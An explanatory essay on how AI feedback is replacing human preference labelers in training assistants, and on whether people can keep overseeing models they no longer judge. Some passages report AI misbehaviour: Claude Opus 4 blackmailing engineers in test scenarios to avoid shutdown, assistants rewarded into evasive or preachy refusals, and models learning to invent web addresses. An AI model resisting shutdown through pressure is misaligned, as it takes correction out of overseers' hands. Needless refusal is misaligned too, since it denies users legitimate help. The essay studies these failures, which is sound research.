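# Keeping human judgment useful as AI feedback replaces human labelers

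## What human labelers do in training, and what AI feedback takes over

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue a sentence, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or admit ignorance. Developers add those habits in a later stage called post-training, much of which requires a signal that distinguishes better answers from worse ones. For the first widely used assistants, that signal came largely from human labelers, people paid to judge model outputs, usually by choosing the better of two answers. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI models now make many of the same judgments using written principles or criteria. Their judgments are called AI feedback, and reinforcement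 learning on them is called RLAIF.

Replacing human labelers with AI feedback saves considerable money and time, but people lose a lot of practice at reading model outputs closely and working out what is wrong with them. Research on automation describes an out-of-the-loop problem, in which people do worse when they must take over a task a machine has been doing for them. Whether something similar happens to the people who oversee AI models depends partly on what work the labelers were doing.

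### From one choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get a rental deposit back from a landlord, and the assistant writes two answers. Answer A lists four steps and gives a web address for a template letter. Answer B gives the same steps more briefly and asks which country the user lives in. A labeler reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

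One label is worth very little. Developers collect tens of thousands of them and fit a second model, the preference model (often called a reward model), which reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard formula that ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

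The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent. If A scores 1.8 and B scores 0.7, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives a 75 percent chance that a labeler prefers A. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the labeler picked A and 1.39 if the labeler picked B, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one.

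Labelers take no part in the last step. The assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then ran the last step on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. It also penalized the assistant for drifting far from its starting point, because a model trained hard enough for high scores can find answers that score well without being good. The reward in RLHF was therefore already a model's estimate of what a labeler would choose. With AI feedback, a model also makes the comparisons used to train the preference model.

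Labelers' mistakes also pass through the preference model to the assistant. Suppose answer A contains a web address that leads nowhere, and the labeler chooses A without clicking on it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's labelers often preferred answers containing non-functional addresses. With enough such labels, a preference model would give higher scores to answers with links, and training would encourage the assistant to invent them.

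### The tasks people had, and who has them now

Choosing between answers is the best-known human task in this process, but people act at five other points as well.

People write the labeling instructions, which can involve real decisions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished model. People also write prompts, which OpenAI needed at the start because few customers were sending its models plain instructions yet. They attack the model to find failures. Anthropic's labelers tried to get help with tasks like planning a bank robbery, and at each turn picked the *more* harmful of two replies. After the labeling, someone has to settle disagreements between labelers. People then evaluate the finished model. At OpenAI, they rated answers from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as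 made-up facts.

Human labelers often disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while random choices would agree 50 percent of the time. How to handle disagreement depends on the labelers' role, and Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. An accurate AI judge (the model that makes the judgments in AI feedback) could fill the first role with little loss. It is a poorer substitute in the second, where labelers are useful because they offer a view the developer does not already have, and accuracy alone would not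 qualify it for the third.

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, an AI judge compares answers against a short list of written principles. An early experiment, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

| Task | Who did it in the Constitutional AI experiment |
|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Researchers, who wrote 16 principles for the AI judge's comparisons |
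| Writing ordinary prompts | People wrote 135,296; a model wrote 474,300 more for the last training step |
| Attacking the model | People wrote 42,496 hostile prompts; a model wrote 140,335 more for the comparisons and 491,142 for the last step |
| Labeling for helpfulness | Human labelers, 135,296 comparisons |
| Labeling for harmlessness | The AI judge, 182,831 comparisons |
| Settling disagreements | No separate human step; the judge applied one randomly drawn principle to each comparison |
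| Evaluating the finished model | Human labelers, 18,409 comparisons |

Models took over all of the labeling for harm and most of the writing of hostile prompts. In later systems, they do even more. Developers now often train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers to one particular prompt. Lambert describes how models write these too, so they now do even part of the instruction-writing.

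The obvious reason to replace human labelers with AI feedback is price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labeled comparison costs about $1.30, while an AI-made one costs one to two cents, including the conversation it is about. At every budget where they trained on both kinds of data, the AI-made data did at least as well, though an AI judge graded the results.

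Their pipeline also changed the meaning of "disagreement", which now describes how often one AI judge's verdicts differ from each other. For each pair of answers, they drew 32 verdicts from the judge, shuffled the order of the answers, and took the majority. On helpfulness, an average of 91.9 percent of the verdicts matched the majority. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a judge can be that consistent and still not reflect human preferences, so two of the authors labeled 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, they agreed with the AI judge 72 and 76 percent of the time and with each other 80 percent of the time. The sample was small, and it tested the model that graded the finished systems, not the one that made the training labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. If that is right, collecting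 more AI labels will not average out the errors, and somebody has to look for them.

It is hard to establish how far AI feedback has replaced human labelers inside the leading companies. Lambert, in a September 2026 version of the textbook, writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that cheaper alternatives have not completely displaced human data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also describes human feedback as still central to post-training. Published work commonly combines human and AI feedback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) begins with human labels, uses them to guide an AI judge, and then scales up to tens of millions of pairs. In a scheme like that, people see a far smaller share of the data, and each human label matters more than it used to.

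### What people learn by labeling

When people make and review labels for training, they also learn about the model or about their own instructions. AI feedback supplies the labels at around a hundredth of the price, but people learn these things from it only if somebody reads what the AI judge has done.

OpenAI's team at first asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might later use the text, and asked narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class. Anthropic's researchers found that their early assistant tended to shut down any sensitive conversation, and traced this to labelers who had been told to judge only harm and had rewarded evasive replies. For the final tests in the Constitutional AI work, Bai and colleagues told labelers that if two replies were equally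 harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that dodged. The training data for the RLHF models in the comparison still included the older labels, so those models were probably still rewarded for evasion.

In both cases the developers learned something. The evidence that labelers themselves got better with practice is weaker. In the earlier Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their labelers had probably improved during the project, but the pool of labelers also changed, so practice may not be the cause.

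How much practice people lose when AI feedback replaces human labelers depends on their role. Contract labelers read the most outputs, and in Anthropic's early work about 20 of them produced some 80 percent of the data. The developer's researchers read fewer, but they write the instructions and can change the training. Outside evaluators, who test a model without working for its developer, may never have labeled for training. Letting contract labelers go may deprive researchers of a source of information, though it does not in itself make them worse at spotting bad answers. OpenAI's researchers spent part of the project answering labelers' questions in a shared chat room, whereas an AI judge given an unclear instruction will usually return a verdict without asking for clarification.

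One group's skill also can't substitute for another's. When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons that their labelers had also judged, the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. This suggests that the groups were applying different standards, though it doesn't show which group was right, and the researchers suspected that the sample was poor.

### Measuring the ability to oversee

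*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. It distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from developers who look for patterns across many outputs and retrain the system, and from compliance officers who enforce rules. Labeling is most like correcting single outputs, and a researcher's job is most like the developers' work.

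From here on, oversight capacity means people's ability to detect a stated kind of error in a model or an AI judge and to act on it in time. A reviewer who sees that a preference model rewards evasive replies lacks this capacity if they have no authority to change the data. The kind of error must be stated because a person can be good at catching one kind and poor at another. Anyone can confirm a dead link, but trained labelers disagree a quarter of the time about which answer is less helpful.

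For the detection half there is an established way of keeping score. Signal detection theory comes from the study of perception, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Imagine a reviewer who checks 1,000 labels made by an AI judge, 100 of them wrong:

| | Label is wrong (100) | Label is right (900) |
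|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 45 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 855 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags, here 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of right labels that the reviewer flags by mistake, here 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. A hit rate alone is worthless as a measure of skill, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100 percent. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

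d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve below it. For 90 percent it is 1.282 and for 5 percent it is −1.645, so d' = 1.282 − (−1.645) = 2.93. The theory assumes that the reviewer's impression of how wrong a label is varies, following one bell curve for right labels and another of equal width for wrong labels. The distance between the centers of the two curves is d'. A reviewer who guesses has a d' of zero.

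The measure is useful when performance changes. Suppose the same reviewer returns after a year away and catches only 73 percent of the wrong labels. If the false-alarm rate is still 5 percent, d' has fallen to 2.26 and the reviewer has become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. If the false-alarm rate has dropped to 1 percent, d' is still about 2.93. The reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag, which a change of instructions might fix.

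Either calculation requires knowing which labels were wrong. Researchers can plant known errors among the items under review, or have careful people judge a sample without seeing the AI judge's answers and treat their labels as correct. The second method depends on having people who can still make those judgments well.

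## The view that AI feedback can replace most human labels

People who favor AI feedback generally want to change what humans do in training, not remove them. A small group writes down how a model should behave, an AI judge applies that text to hundreds of thousands of answers, and people check the finished model. Bai and colleagues set out this view in their Constitutional AI paper of December 2022, writing that they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it entirely. They hoped AI judges would let people concentrate on a small amount of careful oversight, in a form others could read.

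Supporters of this view cite experiments in which models trained with AI feedback perform well. They also have several complaints about the human labels it replaces.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic began with a model it had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so the model would help with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app.

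In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers:

1. The model answered a hostile prompt, such as the one about the wifi.
2. A written instruction told it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts, and the new version advised against the idea.
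4. The model repeated the critique and the rewrite until it had four revisions. Each round used a pair of instructions drawn at random from a list of 16, and these pairs are the "principles" at this stage.

The 182,831 hostile prompts produced about 731,000 revised answers. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these answers so that it would give the revised kind of answer straight away. The training data also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

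The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the model called its first rewrite perfect, then wrote two rounds later that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The rewrites still became less harmful overall, and the first one brought most of the improvement. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference to the scores. Bai and colleagues kept it partly because it might make the model's reasoning more visible, but an inaccurate critique doesn't help much in understanding why the next answer improved.

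In the second stage, an AI judge replaced the labelers. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each hostile prompt, and the judge read the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a different list of 16. One of these principles was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say."

The researchers didn't ask for a bare verdict. They took the probability that the judge gave to each option and used it as the label, so a judge leaning 80 percent toward answer A produced a label of 0.8. The preference model's penalty for a graded label like this is:

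penalty = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Here p is the judge's label for answer A, and q is the probability that A is preferred, as implied by the preference model's two scores. With p = 1, the penalty is the same as for a human choice of A, and it keeps shrinking as A's score pulls further ahead. With p = 0.8, the penalty is smallest when q is also 0.8, which means A's score is ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The penalty grows if the gap widens beyond that, so an uncertain label limits how far training pushes the scores apart.

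This mattered when Bai and colleagues let the judge write out its reasoning before answering. After arguing for one answer, the judge usually gave it a probability close to 100 percent, and assistants trained on those labels became more extreme. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. By the same formula, a single label could then pull the scores at most about 0.41 apart.

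The preference model learned from a mix of the judge's labels and human comparisons about helpfulness, with the human comparisons still making up about 43 percent of the total. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as in RLHF.

### How the models turned out

Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn, 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo scores, in which a model gains points when its reply is preferred. The models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Letting the AI judge reason before choosing made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

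Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which penalized the RLHF models' evasive replies. The researchers also measured harmfulness alone. They drew 256 answers to each of 64 hostile prompts and scored them with a model trained on human ratings of harm from 0 to 4. On that scale, the models trained with AI feedback and the RLHF model trained to be both helpful and harmless all became steadily less harmful during training. Together, the two results are good evidence that AI labels can do this job, but weaker evidence that they do it better than human labels.

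Assistants trained for too long also became harsh with users who sent hostile prompts, and they added stock reassurance to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior, one model firmly said no, explained at length why the idea was harmful, and then told the user that they were valued. The preference model probably kept rewarding such phrases long after they had stopped helping anyone.

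Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and judged from the replies that this helped. This was quick because an AI judge can relabel everything under new wording without anyone commissioning new data. But someone first had to read the replies and notice they had become odd.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, directly compared human and AI labels on the same task, which Anthropic's experiment had not done. The researchers trained two versions of a small assistant from the same starting point, one on existing human labels and the other on a much larger model's labels for the same pairs of answers. The larger model labeled every pair in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer because of its position. The largest labeling model they tried picked the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest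 did so in 56 percent.

Human raters, three to each item, then compared the results:

| | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 76% | 88% |
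| Preference model agrees with new human labels: summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Preference model agrees with new human labels: helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Preference model agrees with new human labels: harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

When raters compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

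In the bottom three rows, the preference models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting what people would choose, yet the assistants trained with them were just as good or better. Part of the gap in prediction arose because the human-trained preference models had learned from the same pool of labels that supplied the test. But Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two preference models that were both trained on AI labels. The model trained on labels from a simpler judge prompt agreed with people 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for the model from their usual prompt, but it produced a worse assistant.

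This is encouraging for supporters of AI feedback, because it suggests that an AI judge can be useful without copying labelers exactly. It also means that a developer can't rely on agreement with labelers as a quick test of a judge. Lee and colleagues concluded that the way to test a preference model is to train an assistant with it and have people evaluate the assistant.

The judge didn't have to be bigger than the assistant either. When a judge of the same size labeled the summaries, raters still preferred the trained assistant to its starting point 68 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the preference model with scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave during training. On helpful dialogue, the same model served as both the judge and the starting assistant, and raters preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time, so the model had improved by training on its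 own scores. But adding AI labels to human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone.

This experiment removed human labels from training, but Lee and colleagues still chose the judge's prompt for each task by checking its verdicts against three to four thousand human-labeled comparisons, and people graded the final assistants. The tasks were also ones that an ordinary rater can judge by reading. The results support using AI labels for training where there are enough human labels to check them. They don't show how a developer could check AI labels without those human labels, or what to do on tasks where raters can't tell which answer is better.

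### Alignment from fewer than 300 lines

Other researchers tried to find out how little human writing would be enough. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model with no assistant training. They used self-alignment, in which a model produces most of its own alignment data from a few principles and examples. By their count, people wrote fewer than 300 lines for Dromedary, while InstructGPT had needed 77,000 annotations.

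The lines contained 195 example prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The model used the prompts as patterns for writing new ones. Of the 195, 175 came from earlier work, and the other 20 described kinds of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events. The principles covered qualities such as ethics, candor and awareness of dated knowledge, and the worked examples showed how to apply them. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. The assistant first writes a private note that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge apply. It then tells the user that it can't know, and offers what it does know.

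The model answered its own invented prompts in the same way, with the principles and examples in its prompt. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the prompts and answers alone, without the principles, examples or private notes, so that it would behave this way without being told to. Dromedary chose its principles before answering and did not start from a model trained with RLHF, whereas Constitutional AI starts from such a model and applies a principle to an existing answer. Sun and colleagues reported that Dromedary beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, on benchmarks.

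In early tests, the researchers found faults that the 16 principles had not prevented. Many answers were too short, and some repeated a relevant passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question. The researchers wrote another prompt asking for fuller answers and trained the model again on the results. The 300-line figure doesn't include the judgment needed to notice these faults and decide that users would mind them.

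Researchers are still working on this approach. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on self-improvement from a model spec (a developer's written description of how its model should behave), cites the Dromedary paper.

### What was wrong with the human labels

Human labels are often criticized for their cost and for disagreement between labelers. Bai and colleagues added that nobody can read the labels in bulk. Developers often keep them private, and even when they publish them, no one can work out what tens of thousands of choices taught the model as a whole. Bai and colleagues guided their AI feedback with 16 principles. Anyone can read these in a few minutes and object to one of them. They admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a larger group of people should rewrite them. It is hard to imagine a similar group revising the 135,296 human labels in the same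 experiment.

They also point to the evasive replies that Anthropic's labelers had rewarded. This is a fair complaint about the labels, but it doesn't show that an AI judge would have done better, since one given the same instruction might well have rewarded the same replies. The advantage of written principles is that once someone spots such a mistake, they can improve the wording, and an AI judge can apply it to every comparison.

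AI feedback also spares people some unpleasant work. To train a model to refuse, somebody has to produce hostile conversations and judge the replies, and Bai and colleagues welcomed no longer needing large numbers of people to do this. In their experiment, people still wrote some of the hostile prompts, but no one had to compare the replies for the training data. They also warned that needing less human work makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly observed.

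Another problem with human labels is that a chatbot may have produced some of them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarize abstracts from a medical journal. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of such abstracts from human ones and ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It classified 21 (46 percent) as AI-written, or 15 (33 percent) when they required it to be nearly certain. Records of the workers' keystrokes fit this result. Five summaries involved no pasting, and at the stricter setting the program classified all five as human.

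The sample had only 46 summaries, so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30 percent for a similar task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

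Both studies asked people to write, and workers paid by the piece have good reason to hand writing to a chatbot. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so fewer labelers may cheat, though they could still paste both answers into a chatbot. When that happens, the developer pays human prices for AI feedback from a model it didn't choose, under principles nobody has written down. Supporters of AI feedback can reasonably say that an AI judge used openly is better than a hidden one. But they also rely on people to check the AI judge, and those people have access to the same chatbots.

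### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic has kept using its method, and by 2024 it had extended a variant to Claude's character. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the company's description of the process. Claude writes messages a user might send, produces several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit a list of traits. A preference model then learns from the rankings. Willison remarked that Claude was in effect training itself.

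In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer text. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that the company uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to make many kinds of training data, including conversations, replies that fit the constitution, and rankings of possible replies. Such rankings are preference labels, so Claude now produces at least some of the labels used to train it.

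*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is 84 pages long and lists several Claude models among its authors, crediting them with first drafts of many passages. Anthropic staff and outside reviewers, including philosophers and clergy, commented on the document. In the original scheme, people wrote the principles and a model applied them, but models now help with the writing too.

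Askell and colleagues mostly explain their reasons and let Claude weigh them instead of giving it rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody foresaw. This may well produce better behavior, but it weakens the argument that principles are easy to read and dispute. It is much easier to check a label against an instruction to choose the less harmful answer than to decide whether it follows from an 84-page constitution that asks for good judgment. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique from outside the company, makes the related complaint that much of the text is deliberately hedged, so a great deal depends on how Anthropic uses it in training. The critics wanted Anthropic to publish more about that training.

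Askell and colleagues put support for human oversight above Claude's other values for the time being, and they do not treat the constitution as a substitute for that oversight. They give it this priority because training is imperfect, so any given Claude model could have unintended harmful values, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

Anthropic has also described a case where such training seems to have worked. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 account of its safety training, the vast majority of the alignment data at the time of Claude 4, in 2025, was standard RLHF data from chats. It contained no examples of agentic tool use, where a model acts through software as well as talking. In that account, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the labels came from people. In fictional test scenarios where it could act, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96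 percent of the time to avoid being shut down.

The company then tried several kinds of new data:

- It trained a model on cases very like the test, keeping only those in which the model had behaved well. Misbehavior fell from 22 percent to 15 percent.
- When it rewrote those replies to include reasoning about values and ethics, misbehavior fell to 3 percent.
- It got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution.
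- In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. A language model had written them, as Anthropic explains in a longer version of the account.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Supporters of AI feedback could fairly call this their best recent evidence, because AI-written text based on a constitution helped with a fault that a large amount of RLHF data had not fixed. This wasn't a comparison of human and AI labels, though. The older data lacked the relevant situations, regardless of who labeled it, and human labels on those situations might have helped too. Anthropic adds that its audits still can't rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

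### Paying experts to write the criteria

Many developers now want human judgment in a different form. Lambert writes that AI feedback began with choosing between two answers and later spread to rubrics, which let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

Suppose an employment lawyer writes a rubric for one prompt, from a user asking what to do about an unfair dismissal. An answer earns 5 points for giving the right deadline, 3 for asking how long the user worked there, and 2 for explaining where to file a claim. During training, the assistant writes many answers, and an AI judge scores each one against the rubric. An answer that gives the deadline and the place to file but doesn't ask about length of employment earns 7 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.7. The lawyer writes the rubric once and may never see any of these answers. If an answer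 gives the right deadline but also invents a court case, it loses no points because the rubric has no deduction for that.

Developers buy such lists from companies that recruit professionals. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that contractors for one of these companies, Mercor, write rubrics that developers use to train and evaluate models, and compares the work to designing a bar exam. Most contractors earn far less than $1,000 an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each.

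The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 workers in this trade for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). According to the investigation, models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write such tests. Mercor and its rivals have recruited lawyers, consultants, chefs, archivists and police captains. Many of the people who take the work have few other options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists among them professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

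Some of these workers write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics. Others write the ideal answer or the reasoning that leads to it. Still others write "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails, because developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems the model can't yet solve. Writing stumpers is good practice at finding a model's weaknesses, and one worker told The Verge that it is much harder than it sounds.

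People still do routine judging. One woman in the investigation wrote rubrics on her first project and, on her second, rated ordinary conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. A former tutor marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker in a recording started and stopped. Cheap AI labels give developers a reason to buy less of this work, but the growth in expert work is much easier to document than any decline in routine labeling.

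Expert work of this kind doesn't necessarily give people a better understanding of the models. Workers usually know a project only by a code name and the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to discuss the project even with colleagues. Someone who writes a rubric under these conditions practices putting a standard into words, but has little chance to learn whether the standard led the model to behave well.

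The data companies sell verified human expertise, so they forbid workers to use AI, and Mercor has its contractors run software that monitors their computers. Workers told The Verge that the time allowed for each task kept shrinking. A retail specialist who wrote requests designed to stump chatbots had her limit cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, pasted her request into two chatbots and asked how to change it so that they would fail. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

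## The view that people lose the ability to oversee what they no longer judge

Supporters of AI feedback want people to write the principles and check the results. Other researchers doubt that people can keep checking well once they stop making the judgments themselves. Their argument is decades older than language models, and much of it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

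Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that engineers who automate a process usually keep a person on hand in case something goes wrong. She argued that automation makes this person's job harder and takes away the practice they need to do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, whether or not people do it well. The rest is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Watching for rare failures is hard to keep up for long, and taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation did, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.

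Operators build skill and knowledge through practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. In an emergency, they also can't easily tell whether a gauge is swinging because the plant is broken or because they are controlling it clumsily. She argued that knowledge of how a plant behaves depends on practice too. People recall what they use often, and they learn it by trying things and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor replacement. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

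Operators also need time to get a sense of what the plant is doing now. In manual plants, they sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. By the time they took over, they had worked out what the process would probably do next, which is more useful than a list of readings. Someone who has to step in suddenly hasn't had time to do this and must act on very little information.

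The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that they relied on skills later operators would never acquire. If so, a plant could run safely for years with these skilled people on standby, and its managers could wrongly conclude that monitoring teaches those skills.

Bainbridge's last premise is about machines that make better decisions than people. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her partial remedy was to have computers decide by methods, and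 at a speed, that people can follow, even if this made them somewhat less efficient.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting with the rudder, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

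Disaster is not inevitable, however. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on automated systems, reports that the researcher Strauch later reviewed a number of incidents, mostly in aviation, and found Bainbridge's ironies as valid as ever. Aviation had still become safer because people had learned more about dealing with them.

### What happens when people take over again

Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex systems, tested part of the argument with a colleague in 1995. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. At the lowest level of automation, people decided without help. At higher levels, they received advice, approved the program's choice or could only veto it. At the highest level, the program did everything. The program then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

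After the failure, people took longer to decide if they had poor situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Their workload ratings showed no clear relation to the level of automation, so being too busy or too idle is a poor explanation. Endsley and her colleague thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person has to put the facts together to choose a route, but can approve one just because it looks reasonable.

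Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for someone who watches what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. Such a person may look at the same information as before, but no longer plans, chooses or carries anything out.

Later experiments had varied results. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that some of them had published in 2014. They named the pattern in it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine did, and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened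 with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people took over from it | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked but made them worse at recovering when it failed. The evidence that it helped is stronger than the evidence that it hurt recovery. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found that people did worse after more automation, and the other four found no such decline. The results for awareness were more mixed, as five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

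The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analyzing information to recommending or choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of help, the correlation with ordinary performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. This would matter a great deal for AI judges, because a judge that prefers answer A has already made the choice, whereas a tool that flags a suspicious web address only analyzes information. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same research group.

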